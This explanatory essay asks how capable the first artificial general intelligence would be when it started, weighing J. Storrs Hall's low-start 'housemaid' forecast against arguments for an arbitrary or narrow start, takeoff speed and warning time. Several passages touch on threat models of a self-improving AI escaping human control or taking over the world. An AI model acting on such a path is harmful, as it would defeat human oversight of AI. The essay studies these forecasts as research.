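# At what level of intelligence would the first artificial general intelligence start?

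## The question and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to learn and do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Writers have disagreed for some two decades about how capable the first one would be when it began to work. Some expected it to have enough general sense to hold down an ordinary job, such as housemaid, secretary or truck driver, and expected its makers to improve it over many years until it could do science. Others see no reason why the first system would start at that level. They think a team that got general intelligence working might have built something very stupid or very intelligent, and would learn which only by running it. A third group doubts whether a single level describes such systems at all, and expects the early ones to be excellent at a few things and useless at most others.

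### Terms

Narrow AI is the contrasting case to AGI: a system competent at one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are standard examples. A passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog rests the whole difference on the word "general". Engineers trained every earlier landmark system for a particular purpose; they trained language models for a purpose too, and to their surprise got something with far wider uses. The writer of the passage concludes that AGI is already here. Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, came to the same verdict in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, which the philosophy site Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

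Whether they are right depends on how well a system must do all those tasks, and the definitions differ on this. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whose wording a commenter examines in *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon Intelligence Explosion*, required systems to match or exceed people "in virtually all domains of interest". Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, described in the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), starts much lower, with an "emerging" AGI comparable to an unskilled person, and goes up to superhuman. In *Intelligence, IE, and SI*, a 1999 message to a futurist mailing list, Billy Brown summed an entity's ability over all the relevant kinds of problem and called it human-equivalent if the total fell within the range of human totals, so a mind could qualify even if it was very bad at some things, provided it was good enough at others.

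Four more terms help keep the dispute from becoming one about words. The *human range* is the span of ability from the least to the most able human adults, on one skill or overall. The *starting level* is how capable the first AGI is when it first works. What counts as AGI depends on the definition, so each definition has an *AGI threshold*, the lowest level of ability that satisfies it. The *overshoot* is how far the starting level is above that threshold. It makes sense to ask whether the first AGI will be only as capable as a housemaid if the threshold is at the bottom of the human range, but not if it is at the level of a good scientist, because a system with a housemaid's ability would then not qualify. Two people who set different thresholds may therefore give opposite answers about the first AGI while expecting the same machines in the same order.

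### Hall's housemaid

The housemaid comes from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. His 2007 book *Beyond AI* graded machine minds with Greek prefixes: hypohuman for those below people, diahuman for those within the range of human ability, epihuman for those somewhat above it and hyperhuman for those far above it. (Two more of his labels, parahuman and allohuman, describe how similar a mind is to ours, not its level.) The diahuman grade is the one that matters for the starting level, because it is so wide that a machine that has just entered it is still below most of the human range.

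Hall made his plainest forecast in *Self-improving AI* (2007), a journal paper he drew from the book. He asked whether a machine could go on improving itself without limit, and thought that a community of machines could, much as science keeps advancing although each scientist slows down and dies. This did not alarm him, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. Any reasonable extrapolation, he wrote, predicted that early human-level AIs "will be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He thus counted a machine working as a secretary as human-level, and expected machines to enter the human range at the end where the work calls for little invention.

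Rosie the housemaid followed two years later, in an argument about jobs. In October 2009 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to popularise the term AGI, and Itamar Arel gathered colleagues at the University of Tennessee to sketch a roadmap towards it. Hall wrote in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a post on the blog of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, that the group began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do and no hand-coded narrow AI could. He suggested the Wozniak Test, named after the co-founder of Apple, which requires a machine to walk into a randomly chosen home and make coffee. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the group's discussions in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* and adopted what they called a pragmatic goal for measuring progress.

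Hall then placed the coffee test within a broader one that Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in AI, had proposed in 2005. Nilsson's test measures progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs, which Hall reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, includes maid, dishwasher and roofer's helper, but also paralegal, computer programmer and geographer. Hall noted that some of these jobs are open to anyone and others take years of training. In the same post, he treated AGI and human-level AI as the same thing and assumed that such a system could do most or all human jobs. He suggested that people might still prosper if engineers built machines whose relative strengths differ from ours, because both sides would then gain from trade. Michael Anissimov, a writer on the risks of AI, called this wildly naive. Hall replied on 2 November in the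 Foresight Institute's *Do we need Friendly AI?* and posted again a few days later.

That post, for the Foresight Institute, describes at least four stages that AI must pass through before it could take over the world, each with a mock species name. *Robo insectis* has rote, hand-coded skills, like a Roomba or an automated call centre. *Robo habilis* is as intelligent as Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, and can handle service jobs in the real world, but not rocket science. *Robo sapiens* covers everything up to rocket scientists, AI researchers and corporate executives. *Robo googolis* is a set of the best *sapiens* machines joined and running fast, about equal to Google as a company. Hall thinks even *Robo googolis* could not take over the world, any more than Google could.

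He offered these as joke names for the grades in his book, but the two lists do not match. Hall placed *habilis* and *sapiens* at opposite ends of the human range, so both fall within the grade he had called diahuman. He estimated that getting from one to the other would take "at least a decade, maybe two". He did not explain the figure, though one of his arguments against a fast takeoff in his 2007 paper was that theory, software and expertise all take years to develop. A more serious mismatch is with his October post. A machine that can clean houses but cannot program or do geography fails Nilsson's test across much of its list, so Rosie is not an AGI by that post's standard. Hall's claim that the first AGI is a housemaid depends on the lower threshold, and he never quite says that he has adopted it.

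Hall came closest in a later, undated post for the Foresight Institute, *AI: how close are we?* He put the lowest level of real AI at the border between hypohuman and diahuman, "equivalent to a dull but functional human". Such a machine would learn by imitation and by being taught, and would not need originality. It would have a built-in limit on the kinds of thing it could learn, as he said quite a few people do. Hall believed that the techniques for it already existed and that it would run on about one rack of servers. But somebody would have to pay for a huge, coordinated project to combine all the known skills, and one more dull human was not worth the price. He thought that might change by 2020. This idea is more specific than the housemaid, and it explains why he expected a low start. If engineers add skills one by one, the first machine to pass as a person will have only the minimum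 skills needed to do so.

The housemaid's place at the bottom of the scale is less clear. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on the blog, objected that housework tests robot bodies, and that a mind shouldn't be marked down for having a poor body. In the Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?*, Hall answered that the brain evolved to control a body and that much of our thinking still runs on that machinery. He supported this with the history of AI. By the end of the 1960s researchers had programs that solved puzzles and did freshman calculus, and they wrongly assumed that a toddler's abilities would come easily afterwards. Hall concluded that "the hard stuff is easy, and the easy stuff is hard". This is a good lesson, but it is difficult to reconcile with his own list of stages. If seeing and handling things are harder to build than calculus, a machine might well do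 some of the work of *sapiens* before it can do the work of *habilis*. Hall ordered his species as an employer would rank them by schooling and pay, and he gave little reason to think that machines must follow that order.

### Three claims

The disagreement involves three claims, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

The *arbitrary start* claim is that nothing about building an AGI fixes its starting level within or near the human range. It concerns what the builders can know beforehand, so someone who holds it should be no more surprised by a dull first system than by a brilliant one.

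Hall predicts a *low start*, meaning that the first system will be general and about as able as a person in routine work. This claim usually comes with a second prediction, that the climb from there to the level of a scientist will be slow. The first prediction could be right and the second wrong, for example if the first AGI started at the level of a clerk and was doing physics within a year.

The claim of a *narrow start* is that early systems will score very high on some skills and very low on others, so an overall level is not very informative. The claim concerns a system's *capability profile*, which is its level on each of many separate skills. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the views of Susan Schneider, who calls such systems "savants" and rejects the common assumption that AI moves in a straight line from narrow systems to human level and on to superintelligence.

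Hall's truck driver shows how easily a low start can be confused with a narrow one. A truck that drives itself and can do nothing else is narrow AI, however well it drives. Hall meant a machine that drives a truck because somebody gave it that job, and that could have learned to answer the telephones instead. The two look alike on the road, but a tester could tell them apart by giving each a different ordinary job, with the instruction a new employee would get, and seeing whether it copes. Success at a single humble job, such as driving a truck, is therefore no evidence that general intelligence starts low.

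The view that the first AGI could start at any level is harder to test, because there will be only one first AGI, and a dull one would fit both this view and Hall's prediction. It is more useful to look at how large the steps are by which AI systems improve, compared with the range of human intelligence, and whether builders can predict what a new system will be able to do. The first AGI would land close to the threshold set by the definition if the steps are small compared with the human range, but could well land anywhere in that range if they are large.

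### Why the starting level matters

The practical stake is warning time. Many people who worry about AGI worry about an *intelligence explosion*, a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that ability rises faster and faster. A service worker cannot set one off. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, written with Goertzel, makes the point with a close relative of Rosie: a "general household factotum" might meet the bare minimum for AGI and still be unable to work in an AGI laboratory. Progress would then continue at its usual rate, since human researchers would still be the bottleneck. (This is why the two reserve the phrase "the first AGI" for a system that can compete with the best human minds.)

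Speed alone does not obviously change this. Hall calculated in 2007 that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. It could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. Yet he wondered whether a sped-up machine with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 would improve itself without end. He chose 140 as roughly what a research scientist needs, and argued that this fits the one per cent or so of people who become scientists and engineers. It fits only loosely, since about one person in 260 scores that high, and IQ is at best a rough guide to what a machine can do. But whatever the exact figure, if research requires some minimum ability, it matters a lot whether the first AGI has it.

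The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses a made-up scale of intelligence, with a chimpanzee at 30, the village idiot at 60, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. If the first AGI appears at around 60 and Hall is right about the pace, the public will have ten or twenty years to see that general machines exist and are improving, and governments will have that long to act before the machines do research. If it appears halfway up, at the same steady pace, that time shrinks to between five and ten years. If it appears near the top, there is no such period. The warning time is even harder to estimate if the first AGI is narrow, because it then depends on a single skill. A system that does AI research well but cannot make a cup of coffee would give no more warning than a genius would, and people waiting for a robot like Rosie would be looking for the wrong kind of machine.

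## The argument that the first system could start at any level

How much warning people get depends on where the first system starts, and the arbitrary start claim is that nobody can know this beforehand. No single author lays out the whole case for it. Its parts are scattered over some twenty years of writing about AGI, some of them in Hall's own work, and they fit together like this:

1. A general learning mechanism has settings, such as its speed, its memory, the data it learns from and the number of copies running. Human job categories fix none of them.
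2. Until somebody finds a missing idea, the machine does not work as a general mind. After that, its ability depends on the settings.
3. The builders will not know in advance which settings match which human level.
4. So the starting level depends on accidents of hardware and design.

The last line is the conclusion, and it is only as good as the other three.

### The settings

The idea of a mind with adjustable settings goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 programming an imitation of a child's mind and then educating it. Hall recounts that Turing hoped a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would leave engineers only a small part to design. The rest of the adult machine would come from its speed, memory and education, so nothing in the design would limit it to the level of a receptionist.

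*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists the advantages digital minds have that grow with computing power. Current language models can take in several books within seconds. More hardware lets a system think faster or hold more in mind at once. Its operators can move it to a better computer, copy it with everything it has learned, and pool the experience of the copies. None of this is possible with people, so human careers are a poor guide to what these settings will be for the first system.

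The settings also change quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (the amount of computation available, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. At that rate, if two teams found the same missing idea four years apart, the later team could run it with ten thousand times the effective compute of the earlier one. A new kind of mechanism might not benefit from the algorithmic gains, but hardware and investment alone would still give the later team about two hundred times as much compute.

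The claim about settings is therefore true, but it proves less than it seems to. For example, any number of copies of a typist might still be unable to do a physicist's work. Training data also reflects human categories more than the other settings do, because people wrote most of it, and a machine that learns by imitating them may end up near their level. One clear exception is a working copy of a scanned human brain, which would start at the level of the person scanned, and its builders would know that level beforehand. Tyler, in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, thinks the idea of suddenly getting machine intelligence this way is too ridiculous to discuss.

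### The missing idea

The argument depends most on the claim about a missing idea. If that claim is false and generality comes by degrees, the builders would have a series of weaker general systems before the first AGI, and could see how much ability each increase in the settings had added. They would know roughly what to expect from the next system. The first one over the AGI threshold would probably be only slightly above it, and the freedom to choose the settings would make little difference to its level.

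Hall's history of AI gives the claim some support. He wrote that the learning programs of the field's first fifty years were of two kinds. Some learned from experience, but only within an area that their programmers had marked out, while others were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, two programs meant to discover new concepts, came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but then stopped making progress. One would expect to find no programs between the two kinds for fifty years if an essential part was missing.

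Hall also argued by comparing people with their closest relatives. Chimpanzees have almost the same genes as people, and Neanderthals had larger brains, yet Neanderthal technology hardly changed in 100,000 years. He thought a difference in kind was needed to explain such a large difference in results, and suggested that it was a general, unlimited ability to learn. This is compatible with the forecast of secretaries and truck drivers, because he suspected that the average person falls just short of this ability. A machine could therefore be a general mind and hold a steady job without it.

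The history of science shows little beyond the possibility of a single missing idea. Bostrom (2014) observes in *Superintelligence* that a problem that looks hopelessly complicated sometimes has a surprisingly simple solution, but adds that the reverse is probably more common. Goertzel (2015), in a review of the book also titled *Superintelligence*, similarly says that a science often moves step by step for a while until a breakthrough redirects most of its effort.

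On the other side, Tyler thinks a sudden rise is more likely if one big insight would solve the problem than if it takes many small ones, and he sees little or no sign of a big one. Figures from Genewein and colleagues support his view. The computation needed to reach a given performance has fallen about threefold a year, which they attribute largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). These figures are better evidence than an impression of the field, but they measure the computation needed to repeat something engineers have already done, so they are weaker evidence about how engineers will first make a machine general.

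There is also a theoretical reason to expect generality to come in degrees. Every learning system needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others. Hall describes the standard trade-off, in which a weaker bias lets a system learn over a wider field, but more slowly. If that is right, engineers could widen a system's field a little at a time, and no single idea would separate general systems from the rest.

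Even if an idea is missing, the first system would start high only if the idea came after computers had become more than powerful enough to use it. Hall estimated in 2007 that only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that one of them working on it full time would only approximate a normal person. If someone had found the idea that year, the first system would have started low because no computer could have run anything better. If the idea comes when computers are much more powerful than it requires, the first system could start much higher, but it might not. Hall also expected early versions to be incomplete and full of bugs, and a badly built system can waste a great deal of computing power.

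### What the builders would know

Goertzel grants in his review that we "can't know that much" about what the first true AGI systems will be like. He and Loosemore had already written in their 2011 essay on the intelligence explosion that, with so many factors interacting, the least expected of them might hold up the whole process or set it off.

Loosemore and Goertzel's best example is hardware. If the first AGI needs a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines, but not a million in a couple of years. If it runs on ordinary computers, its owners can copy it widely at once. Loosemore and Goertzel also think a fairly minor difference in the underlying processes could determine whether an AGI takes five years or two months to double its intelligence. They are describing growth after the first AGI, but such accidental differences would also affect how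 many copies were at work on the first day.

Builders might not know how well a system with given settings will perform, or they might know that but not know which people's intelligence it will match. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data and computation, have reduced the uncertainty about performance for today's models, at least over a limited range.

The second kind is harder to remove. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects that writers who expect runaway growth once machines pass human intelligence never make clear whether they mean average intelligence or that of the smartest person who ever lived. Tyler denies that there is a human level at all, because machines have been overtaking us one field at a time, such as in chess and in factoring large numbers. Genewein and colleagues set the level at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks,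 but they expect the first system that reaches it to be superhuman on many tasks already, since current models are. A team might therefore forecast its machine's test scores quite well and still not know whose job it could do.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call the starting level arbitrary may mean that the builders choose it. The builders do choose the settings, within their budget, but if they don't know what level of intelligence a setting will produce, they can't choose the level until they have run the system at least once. They can, however, start with every setting low and raise the settings in steps. A careful team would do this for safety, and a team with little money would do it because small runs are cheap. Either team's first system would then have low intelligence, and Hall's forecast would come true for reasons quite different from his. A team racing its rivals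 might instead begin with the largest system it could afford.

"Arbitrary" can also mean unpredictable, and the argument is strongest in this sense. The claim is about what people know, so it doesn't require any randomness in the machine. Facts about the chips and the code may completely determine the level even if nobody can predict it.

The premises don't support a third meaning that some people go on to adopt, that every level is equally likely. Suppose all we know is that the first system will think somewhere between 1 and 1,000 times as fast as a person. The chance that it thinks more than 100 times as fast is about 90 per cent if we spread the probability evenly over that range, but one in three if we spread it evenly over the orders of magnitude (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000). Both methods spread the probability evenly, and knowing only the range gives us no reason to prefer either.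 The problem is worse for intelligence, which has no agreed unit to spread the probability over.

The argument shows at most that builders are free to choose the settings and may not know what level will result. It allows for a first system as able as a genius, but does not show that such a system is as likely as one only as able as a clerk.

### The factotum and the researcher

To show that an intelligence explosion is likely once a suitable AGI exists, Loosemore and Goertzel first had to say which AGIs are suitable. Their one absolute requirement is that the machine be able to understand its own design. They begin by treating this ability as part of the meaning of AGI, because an AGI has all the forms of intelligence that people have, and by that time at least some people would understand how AGIs work.

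But the household factotum would match only some people, so they don't count it as the first AGI. They reserve that name for a system that rivals the best human minds, and they say the explosion proper starts when such a system "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

Their definition settles what "AGI" means. Under it, the first AGI cannot be a housemaid, which is also true by the standard of Hall's October 2009 post. The definition also gives a clear point from which to date the explosion. Tyler treats Hall's secretaries and truck drivers in much the same way. He agrees that they would come early, but replies that enthusiasts for a fast take-off might count them as coming before the take-off.

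But the definition leaves open whether anyone will build a factotum first and, if so, how many years will pass before a machine researcher appears. It also leaves open whether the factotum could become a researcher with more memory and training, or would need another new idea. Hall and the defenders of an arbitrary start disagree on these questions. Loosemore and Goertzel deliberately set aside how their self-understanding AGI gets built and how long that takes, so their essay is not evidence for a high start, although it could easily be misread that way.

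High ability also may not bring self-understanding. In a reply published with the 2012 version of Loosemore and Goertzel's essay, the futurist Peter Bishop pointed out that people do not understand their own design and might create an AGI without ever doing so. If the AGI were a neural network, it might not understand itself either. It could then match the best human minds and still lack self-understanding, the one requirement for an explosion. This is a fair objection to the definition but a weaker objection to the explosion, since engineers have been improving neural networks for years without fully understanding them.

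Hall wrote more bluntly in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* that a human-level AI need only know as much about how AI works as an average person does, "which is nothing". He called programming pretty much the hardest thing that people can do, and doubted that a machine could be much better at it than at everything else. That doubt now looks mistaken. Genewein and colleagues do not think current models are general enough to be AGIs, but they report that models have converted a 500,000-line program from one language to another in under two weeks. The ability to do many kinds of ordinary work and the ability to do AI research may not lie on a single scale.

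### Faster and deeper thought

Loosemore and Goertzel say a mind can improve by doing the same thinking faster, which they call an increase in clock speed, or by thinking in a better way, which they call an increase in depth of thought. They consider depth harder to increase, and allow that it may have limits we do not understand. Increasing speed is more routine, because engineers have been making hardware faster for decades.

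Much of their case rests on speed. If an AGI found its own software too complicated to improve, it could leave it alone and move to faster hardware. They argue that there is plenty of room to gain speed this way, because nerve cells exchange signals only about once a millisecond, and a machine that worked like a brain but used electronic parts might run a thousand times as fast.

They measure the result on a scale where 1H is human-level general intelligence. An explosion takes a machine from 1H to 100H or 1,000H. To illustrate 1,000H, they assume the whole factor of 1,000 is in speed and imagine a machine scientist that starts the day with high-school physics and has invented relativity by the end of it.

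At that rate, one day equals a thousand days of human thought, or about two years and nine months. Einstein took nearly nine years to get from leaving school to his 1905 paper on special relativity, so a machine that followed his path would need about three days. But this example assumes that the machine already has Einstein's ability and is only faster. Hall noted that Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people could not, "no matter how long they took", so the factotum may do no more than run a house very well, even with the same thousand days.

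The H scale does not distinguish the factotum from Einstein. Loosemore and Goertzel say that all we can do at present is create human babies "of power 1H", so both count as 1H. They also admit that no precise and objective measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range. The scale may be good enough for describing an intelligence explosion, but it reduces the whole human range to a single point, and the dispute about the first AGI is largely about where in that range it will start.

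The distinction between speed and depth also weakens the claim that ability depends on the settings. Spare hardware most obviously lets the machine run faster or in more copies, and so do more work of the same quality. But a housemaid and a scientist differ in the quality of their work. More memory or better training data might improve quality, but the argument does not show by how much.

Copies might make up for some lack of depth. Loosemore and Goertzel point out that an AGI which had become a world expert could be cloned any number of times to form an instant community of collaborators. The clones would all start with the same bias, however, and Hall's self-improving community of minds needs variety as well as numbers, because its members approach a problem with different biases until one of them finds the bias that fits.

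### Bostrom's train

Bostrom also compares progress in AI to a train journey in which human-level intelligence is one stop and superhuman intelligence is a short distance farther along the track. He writes that "the train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station", and he thinks it will probably go straight through.

Genewein and colleagues agree that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. The advantages they list keep growing with computing power, even after a machine matches a person. They expect the limit to come from diminishing returns or from how far effective compute can grow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a world-changing singularity in 2045, but Goertzel thinks the gap between them will be much shorter than 16 years.

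Bostrom's argument is about how quickly AI would improve, and it leaves the starting level open. Even rapid progress could begin at a low level. The first AGI could have the abilities of a general assistant in January, and its successor could have those of a physicist by summer. This would fit both Bostrom's picture and Hall's low start, but it would contradict Hall's claim that the climb would be slow.

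Bostrom's point supports the conclusion that the first system could start at any level only if the steps in intelligence from one finished system to the next are large compared with the range of human intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that this range is small on the scale of possible minds. If it is wide, builders will finish several systems within it.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* also starts from the premise that the human level is not special, but uses it to argue against a sudden acceleration. Human intelligence is one point on a spectrum that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to us, and there is no reason for runaway growth to begin at that point in particular, though it might begin at another. This is compatible with Bostrom's train, which need not speed up at Humanville either. It is also compatible with slow progress through the human range, provided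 that progress was slow before it. Hall's estimate of a decade or two between the housemaid and the scientist therefore has to depend on how fast AI improves in general, because the human level itself gives no reason for the delay.

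## The argument that gradual progress means a low start

At the end of his 2007 paper, Hall gave his reasons for thinking that AI in general would improve slowly. He was answering Bostrom and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who feared that a machine able to improve itself might get out of human control before anyone could react. If Hall was right, some of his reasons would also keep the first system near the bottom of the human range. Others would only slow its improvement after that, though they are easy to mistake for reasons to expect a low start.

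### Computers and programmers

Hall began by arguing that early systems would need the largest computers in the world. These cost millions of dollars each, and their owners already had plenty of other work for them. He thought that mature software might run a human-equivalent mind on 10 to 100 trillion operations a second, but that early programs would be much less efficient. Even a team that got a supercomputer to itself would not have enough computing power to run anything cleverer than an ordinary person.

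A shortage of computers can end quickly, however, once somebody has a result worth paying for. Yudkowsky argued against gradual progress in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky imagined a project that gets an exciting result and then a hundred times as much computing power to take it further. Hall assumed that hardware would improve a thousandfold in ten years. At that rate, a team that waited for cheaper chips would need nearly seven years to get the same increase.

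Yudkowsky's reply applies more to the second system than to the first. Hall himself weakened the hardware argument more when he went on to write that the hardware was available in principle but the software was not. A lack of hardware would limit the first system's intelligence only if the software were ready before the hardware, and Hall thought the software would come later.

Hall expected the software to be late because automatic programming, the attempt to make computers write their own programs, had been a strong branch of AI until about 1980 but had languished since. Its main survivor was genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, and this ran into the same limit as Lenat's AM and Eurisko. He allowed that a properly structured AI might program better than a person of otherwise similar ability, but he thought the field was a long way from building one.

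This reason is out of date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can now often complete very large programming jobs if the results are easy to check. It predicts that by the end of 2026 they will succeed half the time on such jobs that would take a person years or decades, provided the work requires little invention. For a 90% success rate, it expects the limit to be more like hours or days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

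A footnote in Hall's paper suggests why programming did not have to wait. The computer scientist Lou Steinberg had told him that understanding a specification much simpler than the program itself requires arbitrary knowledge of the real world. On this view, automatic programming failed because the machines knew too little about the world. Language models acquired that knowledge from text, and with it the ability to program. Hall's extrapolation was reasonable in 2007, but an AGI based on such models would not start at a housemaid's level in programming, the skill that matters most for improving AI.

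How much this speeds up AI research is less clear. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of a forecasting model, cites estimates that AI makes programmers between 1.04 and four times as fast. The highest estimate comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overstate how much their company's tools help.

### The child machine

Hall also argued that minds take a long time to train. Turing had proposed the child machine to save labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write an adult mind directly. Raising a machine like a child would take part of one adult's time for twenty years, which Hall put at less than one per cent of the effort. But the machine would begin well below the adult range, and its makers would have to wait while it grew up. Hall noted that people need about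 another decade to become expert in a field, including AI programming, even with "the processing power of a thousand supercomputers". (This is hard to reconcile with his view that a single supercomputer could approximate a normal human mind.)

In another post for the Foresight Institute, Hall described how a machine might improve from the bottom of the human range. His dull but functional machine could do about as broad a range of tasks as a very dull person, but somebody would have to program each new one. To do better, it would have to learn by imitation. It might watch a lot of sweeping and then work out how to sweep a room it had never seen. Hall gave at least even odds that by 2020 machines would learn some things from imitation and careful coaching, but he did not expect one that could educate itself by reading Wikipedia.

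The obvious reply is that only one machine has to grow up, because its makers can then copy it with everything it has learned. They can also run it faster. At a thousand times human speed, a twenty-year upbringing would take about a week, although no human teacher could keep up. Language models largely avoid the need for a teacher by learning from what people have already written, including Wikipedia, so this kind of learning came earlier than Hall expected.

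Training time still slows progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* revised its forecasting model because a company has to train a system before it can benefit from improvements in its software. This change lowered the forecast chance of a very fast rise.

But gradual training does not by itself mean that the first AGI will start at a low level. A model passes through many lower levels during training, and usually nobody puts it to work at those levels. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes a reply from Katja Grace, who has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. She usually uses "discontinuity" to mean that one system does much better than a previous system, and she cares about a sudden change within one system's training only if it leads to such a jump between systems. By the same reasoning, gradual progress during training matters for the starting level only if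 the partly trained model counts as a system in its own right. If the developers keep training the model until it has a physicist's abilities before they release it, the first AGI that anyone else encounters will start at that level.

### Bugs and colleagues

Hall expected early versions to be incomplete and full of bugs. If each bug made the machine only a little less intelligent, fixing them one by one would raise its intelligence gradually, and the first AGI would start low. But Hall gave no reason to expect only bugs of this kind, and a bug can also stop a machine from working as a general mind at all. Yudkowsky notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that "flew but 80% slower". If a machine is like an aeroplane in this respect, fixing its last serious bug could take it well past the AGI threshold.

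His last reason was that self-improvement needs a community of research-level minds. He distinguished the ability to build an equal from the ability to improve without limit, which people often treat as the same thing. A mind with only the first ability might build its equal, which could build another, and so on forever without any of them getting smarter. Improving without limit requires what he called universality, which he suggested may begin near the level of a research scientist. He argued that evolution did not need everyone to innovate, and that one person in a hundred was enough. Even scientists can get stuck in a set way of thinking, and then a field needs a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the prevailing orthodoxy. A rapid take-off could therefore begin only once there were a number of machines at the scientist's level.

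An AI system that can do a researcher's work can also be copied. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the point at which an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with a thousand researchers would then have 30,000 systems doing 900 times as much thinking as its human staff did. They expect software progress to become only about eight times as fast, with a range from two to 32, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas and researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. They still think it about 60 per cent likely that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would then take less than one year.

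This does not show when the machines will be good enough to join. Davidson and Houlden assume systems as capable as a company's own researchers, and Hall said these would take a long time to get. Later evidence also counts against that claim. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a preliminary result in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste (roughly, judgement about which experiments to run), at least on tasks with checkable answers.

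The first AGI's need for a community would not indicate its starting level, because it could be as capable as a brilliant physicist and still need colleagues.

### A decade, maybe two

Hall gave his estimate of the time needed to cross the human range in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared the tasks that machines can do to a rising ocean. If human jobs form a wide, flat plateau, a small rise after the water reaches its edge will flood a huge number of them. Hall answered in his Foresight Institute post on the stages of AI that the plateau isn't really flat, because Rosie is at one end of the human range and the rocket scientist is at the other.

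His estimate implies a starting level, although he did not work it out. If machines take ten to twenty years to cross the human range at a steady pace, and a better one appears every year, each new machine advances by between a twentieth and a tenth of the range. If the AGI threshold is at the bottom of the range, the first machine to cross it can be at most a tenth of the way up, so gradual progress of this kind means a low start.

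However, this conclusion depends on the assumption about yearly machines. "Gradual" describes how much AI improves per year, but the starting level depends on how much it improves from one system to the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example in which the effective IQ of AI triples every year from a tiny beginning. Although the growth rate never changes, the IQ goes from 66 to 200 in one of those years. A laboratory that finished one system a year could go straight from a very dull mind to one of the most intelligent that has ever existed, while a laboratory that finished one a month would gain only about six points in the first month and would pass through many human levels on the way up.

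### A simple model of overshoot

A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements.

Suppose each finished system is more capable than the last by some amount X, which can vary from one system to the next. The AGI threshold is a point on the same scale, unrelated to where the systems fall. The first system above the threshold is the first AGI, and the overshoot is the distance from the threshold to that system.

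The threshold is more likely to fall within a long step than a short one, simply because a long step covers more of the scale. A step of 20 units is twenty times as likely to contain it as a step of one unit. Within a step the threshold could be anywhere, so the overshoot is on average half the length of that step. If a step of length x occurs with probability p(x), the chance that the crossing step has this length is x·p(x)/E[X], where E[X] is the average step. Multiplying by x/2 and adding up over all lengths gives

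mean overshoot = E[X²] / (2E[X]).

Suppose the human range is 10 units wide, with the threshold at the bottom. If every step is one unit, as in the world Hall describes, the mean overshoot is 0.5, and the first AGI is on average only 5 per cent of the way up the range. If 90 per cent of the steps are one unit and 10 per cent are 20 units, E[X] is 2.9 and E[X²] is 40.9, so the mean overshoot is about 7. The table gives three more cases.

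| Steps between systems | Mean overshoot | First AGI within 1 unit of threshold | Elsewhere in human range | Above human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 unit | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% are 1 unit, 1% are 20 | 2.1 | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| 90% are 1 unit, 10% are 20 | 7.1 | 34.5% | 31% | 34.5% |
| All 10 units | 5 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| All 20 units | 10 | 5% | 45% | 50% |

In the row with one large step in ten, a record of gradual progress could mislead a forecaster. Nine out of ten new systems are modest improvements on the one before, so someone who had watched a few of them come out would reasonably call progress smooth. But the large steps make up 69 per cent of the total distance, so the threshold probably falls within one of them. The first AGI is then as likely to be above every human as to be about as dull as Hall expected. If large steps are much rarer, say one in a hundred, Hall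 is probably right.

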